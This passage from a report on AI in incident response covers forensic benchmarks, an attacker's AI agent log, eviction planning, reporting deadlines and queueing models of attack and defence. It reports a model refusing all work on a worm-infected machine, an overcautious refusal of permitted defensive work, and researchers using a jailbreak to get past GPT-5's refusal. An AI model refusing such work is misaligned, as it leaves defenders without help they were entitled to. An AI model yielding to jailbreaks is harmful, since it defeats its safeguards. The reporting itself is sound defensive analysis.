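| Only those from the network | 37.3% |

Most of these simulated attacks last hours, not months, so the 65.3% is not a forecast for an organisation with 90 days of logs. The last row resembles an intrusion on devices that keep no useful records of their own. With all the records, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, the strongest of the models Wang and colleagues single out, gathered enough evidence for 80.3% of the provable actions. A perfect investigator with only network records would therefore prove about half as much as GPT-6-Astra did with all the records.

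Logging has to be set up before the intrusion. Kutscher advises keeping logs well beyond 90 days and sending network device logs to central storage, where an intruder on the device cannot delete them. This need not be expensive. If the wholesaler's gateway wrote 200 megabytes a day, two years of logs would take up 146 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. In one case, CISA used a victim's web logs to identify the scanning that preceded a break-in through a mapping server.

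### What models find when the records exist

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABENCH, the broadest test of forensic skills. It uses 25 incidents from training sites for junior analysts. Each model receives evidence such as recorded network traffic, a copy of a computer's memory or a suspicious document. It runs forensic tools and answers 229 questions, one at a time. For three of the eleven models, the table shows the average share of questions each answered correctly.

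| Type of evidence | Incidents | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 8 | 88% | 88% | 51% |
| Copies of memory and disks | 7 | 79% | 76% | 57% |
| Malicious files | 6 | 74% | 76% | 59% |
| Emails, logs and phishing kits | 4 | 84% | 80% | 73% |
| All | 25 | 82% | 81% | 58% |
| Incidents solved completely | | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The other eight models scored from 71% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 7% for the smallest Llama model. In a separate part of the test, four of the models judged 135 alerts, and GPT-5 got 132 right.

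Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 82% of the questions correctly but solved only a third of the incidents completely. Each incident has about nine questions, so if errors were independent, it would have solved only 17% of the incidents. It did better because errors come in groups. A model that fails to extract a malicious document from the network traffic also fails every later question about the document. These chains of errors, along with badly formed commands, were the main causes of failure for the two best models. Older models had cruder problems. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions, and the smallest Llama model ran out of turns on 63%, often after repeating the same command.

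Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 71% of the questions about how the attacker first got in, and GPT-5 answered 67%. For each model, this was the second-lowest result among the seven stages of attack that Jajodia and colleagues compared.

The test is easier than real work because it assumes that the evidence is intact and its questions reveal what to look for, even after Jajodia and colleagues reworded them to reveal less. The models tested are also out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were no longer available by the end of 2025, and newer versions have replaced the two leaders.

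Wang and colleagues' test is newer and gives models less help. The model starts with three unverified leads, two of them from harmless activity, and has to write a report that cites the records behind each claim. Following up the leads alone yields enough evidence for 16.4% of the provable actions when all records are available, so GPT-6-Astra had to investigate well beyond them to reach 80.3%. Averaged across eleven models and all the logging conditions, the models gathered enough evidence for 44.3% of the provable actions but cited enough for only 25.0%. A colleague using the report would have to search again for the evidence it left out.

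Models also did badly when the available records changed. In one run without network records, an agent searched for a web log that no longer existed and never found the computer's own records, which would have proved the action. *DiagChain* (2026), which tests whether models can put the steps of an attack in order, found that smaller models often ignored evidence they had already seen, while larger ones struggled with the order of the steps. Begimher and colleagues report that Amazon's investigation agent found only 18% of the facts beyond the alert in cases of malicious files, because the cloud's log records little about them.

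### What an attacker's agent leaves behind

An attacker who works through an AI agent may leave a new kind of evidence, because the agent's software can store each instruction, command and result, along with the model's explanation of what it is doing. Investigators usually have to infer an attacker's intentions from traces, but they may be able to read them in a session log.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, recovered such a log from a campaign in May 2026. The attacker, a Chinese speaker, sent instructions over the messaging service Telegram to an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory, which put the whole workspace on the public internet, including passwords for AI services, target lists, attack programs and session logs.

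The log records how the agent chose its targets. It first downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations, one of them vulnerable. The attack failed because the target did not have the settings the exploit needed. The agent judged that Langflow was not worth more effort, compared ten other product families and switched to n8n, a program for automating office tasks. It found three vulnerable installations, but their forms required a login, and a scan of more than 50 other installations found no forms that could be used without one. The recovered session ends there.

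Unit 42 confirmed successful attacks only where the attacker worked by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a summary for colleges in Texas, repeats Unit 42's view that the agent failed by a narrow margin. No target the agent examined met the conditions for the attack, so the log does not establish that the margin was narrow. The log does show that requiring a login was enough to stop this agent.

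Evidence of this kind depends on the attacker's mistakes. The same attacker had told Codex not to store its responses, and Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations. Another file, which listed targets of a mass attack, was gone before the researchers arrived, so nobody knows how many victims there were. The logs were on the attacker's server, where a victim could not have found them. AI companies hold records too. OpenAI confirmed that it had refused some requests and disabled an account it linked to the campaign. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no such records.

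The PaperCut attacker's exposed server was more useful to victims. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit* reports that it held the agents' written instructions, logs of 2,165 attempts and packaged data from victims' networks. Hunt.io passed the data to national cyber security teams, which took over notifying the victims. The files also showed that the attacker kept access to Linux machines through a scheduled task that reopened a hidden connection, so victims can look for that task directly. But the logs confirm only five interactive sessions, in which the attacker could type commands on a victim's machine, while GreyNoise counted 440 systems entered, so investigators should not treat an attacker's files as a complete list of victims.

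### Evicting at once, or learning the extent first

When the wholesaler finds a hidden program on its file server, it can remove the program immediately or leave it in place while investigators look for others.

Removing a foothold as soon as it is found doesn't remove the intruder if there are others. BRICKSTORM intruders typically worked through one infected device and kept two or more others in reserve. If a search has an independent 90% chance of finding each of three footholds, it has only a 73% chance of finding all three. Losing one foothold also alerts the intruder, who can then change methods.

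Waiting to remove the intruder gives them time to steal more, and it helps only if they don't notice the investigation. Yoder and colleagues describe a victim whose intruder installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun. A built-in timer kept it from contacting its controllers until a date months later, so a search of network traffic would have missed it. To avoid alerting the intruder, investigators should not discuss their plans by email on the network they are investigating.

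Whether to evict an intruder immediately or investigate further first depends on how much damage the intruder does each day. Suppose, with invented figures, that a failed eviction costs €2 million, and that five more days of investigation raise the chance of complete removal from 40% to 80%. Waiting then saves €800,000 on average, so it is worthwhile if the intruder causes less than €160,000 of damage a day. A spy who has been reading email for a year may well cause less than that, but a ransomware group with domain administrator rights could cause €2 million of damage overnight. The company should stop such a group at once, even if it has to repeat the eviction later. If a model cut the investigation from five days to one, waiting would be worthwhile at up to €800,000 of damage a day, so the company could investigate fully before acting in more cases.

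The official advice for deep intrusions is to investigate first. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* covers a 2020 espionage campaign that hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. Under this guidance, agencies establish which systems and accounts the intruder could have reached, then follow a fixed sequence of steps.

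1. Cut the network off from the internet.
2. Reset the password of krbtgt, the account that protects the login tickets of a Windows domain, twice.
3. Remove the known malicious programs and rebuild the machines that the intruder altered.
4. Change the other passwords and keys, and restart every computer.
5. Check that every step is complete, and only then reconnect.

An intruder who has stolen the krbtgt password can forge a login ticket for any user. The password has to be reset twice, because Windows also accepts tickets made with the previous password. The second reset has to wait until the first has reached every domain controller, which can take a long time on a large network. Switched-off laptops at home cause further delay. A model can track which machines are finished, but it can't make these steps much faster.

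Models can already draft a plan to remove an intruder, but the drafts leave gaps. For *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) broke into ten cloud computers and gave 23 models a copy of each disk, along with the alerts from a security product. Between 60 and 70% of the attacker's actions had raised no alert. The models had to find everything the attacker had done and write a clean-up plan. Other models graded the results, and their marks agreed closely with a human expert's.

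Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, while GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. No model did a complete job on any of the ten computers. Their plans usually stopped the malicious program but often left out changing the stolen passwords or checking that the repair had worked. The models averaged 75.4% for finding malicious programs, files and addresses, but 58.8% for finding what would let the intruder return after a restart or clean-up, such as scheduled tasks and extra accounts. A conventional scanner scored 2.1% on that second task.

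A written routine from experienced responders raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection of ways the intruder could return from 68% to 88%, and its planning for them from 49% to 75%. But another model, GLM-5.1, got 12 points worse at detection on one computer, perhaps because it stopped looking once it finished the routine. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) describes a free tool that gives human responders similar help by matching countermeasures to the attacker's methods.

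A model may refuse to help during an incident. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt to investigate one of the ten computers, which a worm had infected, so its averages cover only nine. Jajodia and colleagues had to use a known jailbreak before GPT-5 would complete their forensic tasks. An organisation that plans to rely on a model should test it on realistic evidence beforehand and have a second one ready.

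### Restoring systems

According to Kutscher, the ransomware groups that attack backups delete them from cloud storage and attack the systems that check logins. Some create administrator accounts that still work after passwords are changed. Others encrypt the storage beneath the virtual machines, which disables all the machines at once.

Recovery time therefore depends on preparation. Kutscher advises separating the backup system from the company's Windows domain, so that a stolen domain administrator account cannot open it, and keeping backups in storage where nobody can alter or delete them for a set period. If the wholesaler has done this, it can start copying data back as soon as it has clean machines. If not, it may have to re-enter orders from paper and ask customers for copies of their invoices, because a model can't recreate lost records.

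Even with good backups, copying the data back takes time. Moving 20 terabytes takes at least 44 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and about four and a half hours at ten gigabits per second. Testing a full restoration once a year would show the wholesaler which of these figures applies and whether the backups work at all.

The investigators' findings determine which backup is safe. If the intruder got in on day 8, the backup from day 7 is clean, but the one from day 9 may contain the intruder's program. If the intrusion lasted more than a year, a company that keeps backups for only a month has no clean copy of the infected systems, so it has to reinstall the software from the makers' originals and restore only the data from backup. It should still keep the old backups, because they may hold the only remaining evidence.

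### Reporting before the investigation is finished

Legal reporting deadlines often expire before investigators know what happened. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data, while the NIS2 Directive, through national laws, covers serious incidents at mostly larger organisations in sectors such as energy and health. The Cyber Resilience Act, described earlier, covers software makers. In the US, a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule applies to listed companies.

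| Rule | First report due | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach | Further details in stages |
| NIS2 | 24 hours after becoming aware | Fuller report at 72 hours, final report within a month of that |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours after becoming aware | Fuller report at 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available |
| SEC rule | 4 business days after deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors | Amendment when missing facts become known |

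A 2022 US law requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once CISA's implementing rule is in effect. US states also have their own breach laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours.

European data protection authorities start the reporting period when an organisation is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data. If the wholesaler reaches that point at noon on day 10, its report is due at noon on day 13, a day before its staff install the fix on the gateway. A model that finds the evidence sooner therefore also makes the report due sooner. Under the SEC rule, the period starts when the company decides that the incident is material, a decision it must not delay unreasonably.

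None of these rules requires a finished investigation. The GDPR lets organisations provide information in stages, and the SEC rule lets a company state that certain facts are not yet available. The first report should therefore separate what the records prove from what investigators suspect. This takes more care when a model writes the draft, because models can treat an empty search as proof that nothing happened, as they did in the triage tests. A customer whose data may have been stolen needs to know whether the logs show no copying or are missing for that week. Investigators should check every claim in the draft against the record it cites, and leave out any claim that cites none.

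## Calculating which phase limits the defence

An organisation can usually identify its limiting phase, the slowest defensive task, from its own ticket records. To predict what happens when AI speeds up both attackers and defenders, it needs a model of both sides, and the result depends heavily on which rates AI improves.

### Finding the limiting phase in the records

For every item of work, staff need to record when it arrived, when somebody started on it and when they finished. Waiting time runs from arrival to start, and working time from start to finish. The table shows invented figures for an average week at the wholesaler.

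| Task | Items arriving | Items finished | Average wait | Work per item | Work needed | Staff time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing fixes | 12 | 10 | 3 weeks and rising | 2 hours | 24 hours | 20 hours |
| Triaging alerts | 200 | 200 | 40 minutes | 15 minutes | 50 hours | 80 hours |
| Investigating escalated alerts | 5 | 5 | 2 hours | 3 hours | 15 hours | 30 hours |

Utilisation is the work needed divided by the staff time available. It is 120% for installing fixes, 63% for triage and 50% for investigations. Installing fixes is therefore the limiting phase, and its queue grows by two fixes a week, or about 100 a year. A model that halved the time per alert would not shorten this queue unless the analysts could spend the saved time installing fixes. A model that cut each installation from two hours to one would let the staff install 20 fixes a week and clear a backlog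 of 30 in about four weeks.

Triage would then need attention, even though its queue isn't growing. Waiting and work together take 55 minutes per alert, longer than the 29-minute average breakout time that CrowdStrike reports. Once every queue is stable, the limiting phase is the one that takes longest relative to the time the attacker needs.

Averages can hide the longest waits. *Performance SOC metrics, part 1* (Hencinski, Weber and Kenane, 2020) describes how the security company Expel instead tracks the time within which its analysts pick up 95% of alerts. Expel also watches the waits for low-severity alerts, because an overloaded team neglects these first.

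The starting time is the record most likely to be missing. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) notes that the usual SOC measures record elapsed time rather than effort and are not broken down by task. It assumes, based on experience, that analysts spend 20% of their effort on triage, 50% on analysis and 30% on documentation. A team could get better figures by timing a sample of its tickets for a few weeks.

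Without working times, the number of items a team finishes can be mistaken for its capacity. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) reconstructs a logistics company's ticket backlog from the times when tickets were opened and resolved, and uses it to estimate the number of staff to within 8% of the company's own records. Staff resolved about 33 tickets a day for most of 2019 and only 15 a day after April 2020, which the paper treats as a fall in capacity. But the later backlog was smaller and stable, so fewer tickets must have been arriving, and these figures don't show how many the staff could have handled.

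Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, faces the same problem with public issue trackers, where software projects list bugs and other tasks. In the two main samples, 94 to 100% of new items joined queues where work arrived at least as fast as people finished it. Some of these teams may have been keeping up, because the figure includes queues where the two rates were about equal. A stronger sign of overload is that items in these queues took about three times as long to resolve as items in shrinking queues.

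Little's law, from queueing theory, can be used to check the records. In a stable queue, the average number of open items equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time an item stays open. If ten tickets arrive each week and closed tickets took two weeks on average, about 20 should be open. If the list shows 36, the other 16 are probably forgotten tickets. Stucke found that items left untouched for a year or more inflated the backlog of two public trackers by a similar factor, about 1.8.

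### Why busy phases gain most

Waiting time rises steeply as a team approaches full utilisation. For one worker with random arrivals and typical variation in the length of jobs, the average wait is

wait = working time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the utilisation. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, gives the example of demand rising two and a half times, which takes utilisation from 30% to 75% and makes the average wait seven times as long.

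The formula also shows that a faster model cuts waiting time most where workers are busiest. If a task takes two hours and the worker is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 18 hours. If a model halves the working time, utilisation falls to 45% and the wait to 49 minutes. For a worker who is busy only 30% of the time, the same improvement cuts the wait from 51 minutes to 11.

A phase can be overloaded without a queue forming, because people may do the work less thoroughly instead. Beale found that fixes to Linux kernel code more than six months old tripled, from 4,498 between April and September 2025 to 13,562 in the same months of 2026. The median time from writing a fix to accepting it rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 days, but the share of fixes with a recorded test fell from 12% to 7%.

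### A model of flaws, patches and attackers

An organisation's records show which phase limits its defence now, but not how that changes when attackers speed up. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) combines a queue of flaws waiting for patches with a branching process, in which each attacker targeting a flaw can attract others. The model has no fixed unit of time, so the steps below use weeks.

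1. New flaws appear at random, at a rate of γ = 0.8 a week.
2. Defenders discover each flaw at a rate of δ = 0.25 a week, so discovery takes four weeks on average.
3. Discovered flaws join a queue, and defenders patch them in order at a rate of μ = 1 a week. New arrivals use up most of that capacity, so the effective patching rate is only μ − γ = 0.20. A discovered flaw therefore takes five weeks on average, four of waiting and one of work.
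4. Attackers find each flaw independently at a rate of λ₀ = 0.4 a week, and each active attacker attracts others at a rate of λ = 0.4 a week.
5. Each active attacker exploits the flaw at a rate of θ = 0.25 a week and then leaves. The group of attackers on a flaw therefore grows at a net rate of κ = λ − θ = 0.15 a week.

After t weeks, the expected number of exploits of an unpatched flaw is

(θλ₀/κ) × ((e^(κt) − 1)/κ − t)

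| Weeks since the flaw appeared | Share of flaws still unpatched | Expected exploits by then |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40% | 7 |
| 18 | 9% | 50 |
| 36 | 0.3% | 956 |

A flaw lasts nine weeks on average, but the average number of exploits per flaw is 34, not 7, because the few flaws that stay open for months account for most of the attacks. The exact average is

(θλ₀/κ) × ((g − 1)/κ − 1/(μ − γ) − 1/δ), where g = δ(μ − γ) / ((μ − γ − κ)(δ − κ))

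At the starting values, g is 10 and the average is 0.667 × (60 − 5 − 4) = 34.

This average is finite only if both δ and μ − γ are greater than κ. For a flaw that has been open a long time, the number of attackers grows by about 16% a week, while the share of flaws still unpatched falls by about 18%. Each week therefore adds about 5% fewer exploits than the week before, so the total stays finite. If the number of attackers grew faster than the slower of the two defensive rates, each week would add more exploits than the last and the total would have no limit. "Unbounded" means the average has no finite value, not that every flaw attracts endless attacks.

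### When both sides double their speed

Cosandal and colleagues then let AI double the attackers' two arrival rates, λ and λ₀, and the defenders' discovery and patching rates, δ and μ. They hold γ and θ fixed to isolate the effect of AI. The effective patching rate rises sixfold, from 0.20 to 1.20, because no extra flaws arrive to use up the new capacity. But attacker growth rises from 0.15 to 0.55 and overtakes discovery, which reaches 0.50, so the expected number of exploits becomes unbounded. The limiting phase moves from patching to discovery.

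With attackers twice as fast, defenders would need more than 2.2 times their original speed to make the average finite again, and about 2.27 times to bring it back to 34. At 2.5 times, the average would be below 7. Near the 2.2 threshold, a small difference in speed therefore has a large effect on the average.

The conclusion also depends on holding θ and γ fixed. The first two rows below are from the paper, and the others come from putting different values into its formula.

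| Rates that double | κ | δ | μ − γ | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| λ, λ₀, δ and μ | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | unbounded |
| λ, λ₀, δ, μ and θ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| λ, λ₀, δ, μ and γ | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | unbounded |
| All six | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

An AI model that helps attackers find targets would probably also help them exploit those targets faster, which is a good reason to double θ. Expected exploits then fall to 6.6, and defenders are better off than before. But part of this fall comes from the assumption that attackers leave after one exploit and stop attracting others. An exploit can stay public after its author has moved on, so 6.6 is probably too optimistic.

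If every rate doubles, the same events happen in half the time and the count per flaw stays at 34. But twice as many flaws appear each week, so exploits per week also double, from about 27 to 54. An earlier model that shares two authors with this one gives a similar result. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), speeding up everything fourfold raises exploits from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time, while the backlog stays the same and attackers still exploit 41% of flaws.

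Whether equal AI improvement favours attackers in these models therefore depends on what it speeds up and on whether the measure is exploits per flaw or per week. Equal improvement is itself an assumption. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), agents scored higher at repair than at attack in two of five unpublished test environments and lower in the other three.

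### Dividing a fixed budget

Cosandal and colleagues also prove how defenders should divide a fixed total b = δ + μ between discovery and patching. Expected exploits are lowest when the discovery rate equals the effective patching rate:

δ = μ − γ = (b − γ)/2

A flaw's average life is 1/δ + 1/(μ − γ). If the sum of the two rates, δ and μ − γ, is fixed, the average life is shortest when they are equal. This holds regardless of how attackers gather on a flaw, as long as their behaviour doesn't affect how quickly defenders patch it.

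At the starting values the budget is 1.25, and balancing it lowers expected exploits only from 34 to about 30. The effect is much larger when both sides double. The defenders' budget is then 2.5, of which 2.0 goes to patching and 0.5 to discovery in the paper's example. Moving 0.35 from patching to discovery makes both effective rates 0.85, well above attacker growth of 0.55. By the same formula, expected exploits, previously unbounded, fall to about 3.8. This calculation isn't in the paper either. It shows that even with θ and γ fixed, the defenders in the example lose because they divide their improvement badly, not because equal improvement must favour the attacker.

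Real defenders may not be able to shift effort as easily as the result assumes. It treats discovery speed and patching speed as taking equal effort to improve, and lets a unit of one replace a unit of the other. But a scanner can't do the work of a maintainer who reviews patches. Stucke estimated what share of critical issues teams could handle if they reserved up to a quarter of their capacity for them. At Qt, a maker of software tools, the share rose from 12.8% to 98.1% if projects that shared staff could help one another. At MariaDB, a database project, it stayed at 14.2% because the possible helpers had no time to spare.

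Organisations can still use the rule as a guide by comparing how long flaws stay undiscovered with how long known flaws wait for a fix. In the Linux kernel, the median flaw fixed in 2026 was 4.9 years old, while a finished fix took about five days to be accepted. Those five days exclude the time needed to write the fix, but discovery was probably still much slower. The thousands of unpatched Glasswing findings suggest that fixing is the slower phase in many other open-source projects.

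### What the model leaves out

The model describes a steady state, in which defenders eventually discover flaws as fast as new ones appear, so faster discovery puts no lasting extra load on patching. But decades-old software contains many undiscovered flaws, and a better search can find many of them at once. Beale estimates that if defects in older Linux code kept turning up at three times the former rate, the work of fixing them would rise to about 2.5 times its former level. If discovered flaws entered the model's patching queue 2.5 times as fast, arrivals would rise from 0.8 to 2.0 a week, the most defenders can patch after doubling their speed. The queue would then grow without limit, and patching would replace discovery as the limiting phase.

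Patching times in the model are also too regular. Yun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and found that very long delays were far more common than they would be under the exponential distribution. With delays like these, the share of flaws still open eventually shrinks more slowly than the number of attackers grows, at any steady growth rate. The average would then be unbounded whenever κ was above zero, however quickly defenders patched most flaws.

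But attackers don't multiply for ever. Cosandal and colleagues also analyse a version of the model in which each attacker attracts fewer others as time passes. In their example with λ = 0.5 and interest fading at a rate of 0.1, the expected number of exploits of a flaw never exceeds e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, even if nobody patches it. Attackers can also run out of targets. Only about 1,000 PaperCut servers, for example, were reachable from the internet. The model is therefore better at showing which defensive rate is too low than at predicting the number of attacks.

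The defenders in the model patch flaws in order of discovery, even when attackers are already using the last one in the queue. Suppose that only one flaw in ten attracted attackers, and that staff could recognise these flaws and drop other work to patch them. Urgent flaws would then wait only for one another, and their effective patching rate would rise from 0.20 to 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 without extra capacity. In Stucke's replay of past records, taking severe items first cut the estimated delay for critical items by 227 days at Apache and 59 at Mozilla. Prioritising does not help with undiscovered flaws, although an attack can itself reveal a flaw, as it did at PaperCut.

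This calculation leaves out detection and containment, so an exploit counts the same whether software isolates the machine within two minutes or the intruder encrypts the whole network. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) also models the spread from machine to machine. In simplified form, an intrusion dies out if defenders isolate compromised machines faster than each one leads to another. If an intruder needs 29 minutes on average to reach the next machine and defenders need 20 minutes to isolate each one, every compromised machine leads to about 0.7 others, and the intrusion ends after about three machines on average. If isolation takes an hour, each machine leads to about two more, and the intrusion can spread through the network.

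Faghani also simulated a network with a few highly connected machines and eight times the usual rate of discovering flaws. Doubling the capacity to fix flaws left 66% of the network compromised, weighted by the importance of each machine. Weakening the connections between machines by 60% left 83% compromised, and doing both left 62%. Faghani concludes in the summary that weakening connections can work better than faster fixing in such networks, but faster fixing worked better in these results. The networks were invented, so the results are weak evidence for either view.

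Finally, the model uses the same rates for every flaw, whether it is in a school's print server or a bank's payment system. An organisation would get a more useful answer by making the comparison for its most critical systems, using discovery and patching times recorded for those systems alone.

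## Whether equal AI capability favours attackers

Attackers and defenders can often use the same AI models. A common claim is that attackers gain more than defenders when both sides have equally capable models. The queueing model by Cosandal and colleagues doesn't settle this, because doubling both sides' speed raised or lowered the number of exploits depending on which rates doubled. The answer depends on whether attackers can put the same model to better use than defenders can.

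### Who makes the claim, and what it means

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues most directly that equal AI capability favours attackers. It reasons that attackers lose less when they fail, that fixes reach systems slowly, and that AI provides the scale attackers want but often lacks the reliability defenders need. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the US think tank CNAS, is more cautious, arguing that AI has helped defenders until now but that the newest models may help attackers more. Murphy and Stone limit their claim of an attacker advantage to organisations that neglect their security.

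In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how AI would change nine standard arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and finds no single answer. An article on the national security site Lawfare argues that AI makes the least difference where the stakes are highest, partly because large organisations have more data for their defensive models.

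Equal AI capability favours attackers if it shifts the balance towards them, whether or not they already had the advantage. The answer also depends on whether the measure is the success rate of attacks or the number of break-ins, since Lohn points out that more frequent attacks can outweigh better defence against each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders use AI to cut the success rate from 5% to 2%, while attackers use it to launch 1,000 attacks instead of 100. The number of break-ins would still rise from 5 to 20.

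### One way in, but many steps

An attacker needs only one open weakness, so a defender has to close them all. Lohn imagines a strong defensive agent that finds and closes a million weaknesses, and a weaker attacking agent that finds only a thousand. If any of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in. If there were 1,001,000 weaknesses and both agents searched at random, the defender would close 99.9% of them, but the attacker could still expect to find about one that was open. If the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one finds, the attacker has no way in.

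A flaw usually gets an attacker only as far as the first machine. The intruder must then get past several more defences, and a mistake at any of them can end the attack. An intruder with an 80% chance of passing each of five steps unseen passes all five about one time in three. The PaperCut attacker entered 440 systems and gained domain administrator rights at 12 victims, although the attacker never pressed on against many of the others. Some attacks have only one step, such as Lohn's example of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read other users' private data straight from web servers.

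AI makes it easy to repeat an attack, and ten independent attempts, each with a one-in-three chance of success, would succeed at least once 98% of the time. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an article in which Lohn warns that layered defences may break down against adaptive attackers working at scale. But the attempts are not independent if the defender learns from them. Suppose that catching the first attempt lets the defender cut the chance of passing each step to 50%. The chance that at least one of the ten attempts succeeds is then about half. Repetition therefore helps the attacker most when nobody examines the failed attempts.

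### Acting at once

An attacker can use an exploit as soon as it works, while a defender has to test a fix, get approval and install it. Lohn expects faster models to help attackers more where bureaucracy limits how fast defenders can act. Defenders may need approval to buy a tool, hire someone or wipe an infected computer, which attackers rarely need.

Lohn counters that attackers are already fast, so defenders have more time to save, above all in installing fixes widely. Much of an attack, such as a network scan or a download, already takes only seconds, and a model can hardly shorten it. But the time defenders save depends on managers changing the rules, for example by giving one approval for all routine updates to a product instead of approving each one separately.

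Defenders can also slow the attacker down, since they control the systems under attack. They can lock an account after several wrong passwords, or hold large transfers until somebody approves them. If the wholesaler's file server holds 600 gigabytes, an intruder with a connection of one gigabit per second can copy everything in 80 minutes. A limit of 100 megabits per second for each account would stretch that to more than 13 hours, which raises P in Schwartau's rule without any AI. The limit does little to protect a single valuable file, and it slows employees who move a lot of data.

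### Failures that cost little

A model that is right one time in ten can be useful to an attacker, who can try again after each failure. A defender relying on the same model could shut down the order system nine times by mistake, which would do more harm than most intruders. The agent in Unit 42's case gave up on one product and found no way into a second, but the attacker lost little more than computing time.

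Failed attacks can hurt the attacker by revealing information. Defenders who catch one can share its traces with others, often automatically, and may follow it back to the attacker's servers. Lohn notes that attackers can't share new techniques as freely, because defenders read the same forums. The harm depends on what the attacker has to hide. A spy who uses a secret zero-day may lose it at the first failure, but a criminal using a public exploit has no secret exploit to lose.

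Defenders can tolerate failures too, as long as the model isn't acting on a live system. A wrong guess in a search for flaws takes some time to review, and a test can reject a bad patch before anyone installs it. Attackers' greater tolerance for failure therefore matters most in containment and in installing updates, where mistakes interrupt people's work.

### Searching first, and how the balance scales

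If equal models find the same flaws, a defender who searches first can fix them before an attacker looks. The maker of a commercial program also has its source code, which outsiders usually lack, though everyone has the code for open-source software. Inside a company's network, defenders can also use more computing power than intruders. Lohn notes that a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of internal software for vulnerabilities, while an intruder could neither scan it there nor send it elsewhere without risking detection.

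Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when both sides search harder. In their simplest model, a system has N flaws, the attacker's effort finds A of them and the defender's finds D. The expected number of zero-days, here flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not, is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

In the model, the number of flaws that only the attacker finds equals the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender missed. The model assumes that the two searches are unrelated, that nobody introduces new flaws and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort.

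If both sides find the same number of flaws, more effort by each at first helps the attacker, because two small random searches rarely turn up the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, who has by then found most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in ground invasions, where an attacker can go round a defensive line until the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border.

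The formula treats a flaw as closed once the defender has found it, but machines stay exposed until someone installs the fix. The second column below applies the formula to a system with 100 flaws. The last two columns extend it by also counting flaws that both sides have found, in proportion to the share of machines still without the fixes.

| Flaws found by each side | Zero-days | Usable flaws per machine, 20% without fixes | Usable flaws per machine, 60% without fixes |
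|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 80 | 16 | 28.8 | 54.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

In this extension, the attacker's position has a turning point, after which it worsens, only if more than half of the machines have the fix when the attacker strikes. It eventually worsens with 20% of machines unpatched, but never with 60%. The extension understates the attacker's advantage, because attackers can also study the fixes to learn of flaws they had missed. Faster discovery therefore helps defenders only if they install fixes quickly enough.

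Garfinkel and Dafoe also show that overlapping searches favour the defender, and suggest that highly optimised tools may overlap more than human researchers do. The best evidence in 2019 came from human researchers and suggested that two parties seldom found the same flaw. The Glasswing duplicates showed that today's searches overlap to some extent, but nobody has measured how much.

In their paper, they leave the short-term effect of automation open, but expect it to benefit defenders in the long run if they can find most flaws faster than developers add new ones. Nobody knows how close current software is to the point where searchers run out of flaws, but the tens of thousands of unreviewed Glasswing candidates suggest that much open-source software is still far from it.

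### Organisations that do not invest

Scaling theory compares two sides that both make an effort, but Murphy and Stone object that many companies don't. These "trailing-edge organizations", as Murphy and Stone call them, rely on old software, have few security staff and install fixes late. In the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, a second check besides the password, and 19% had trained staff in security during the past year.

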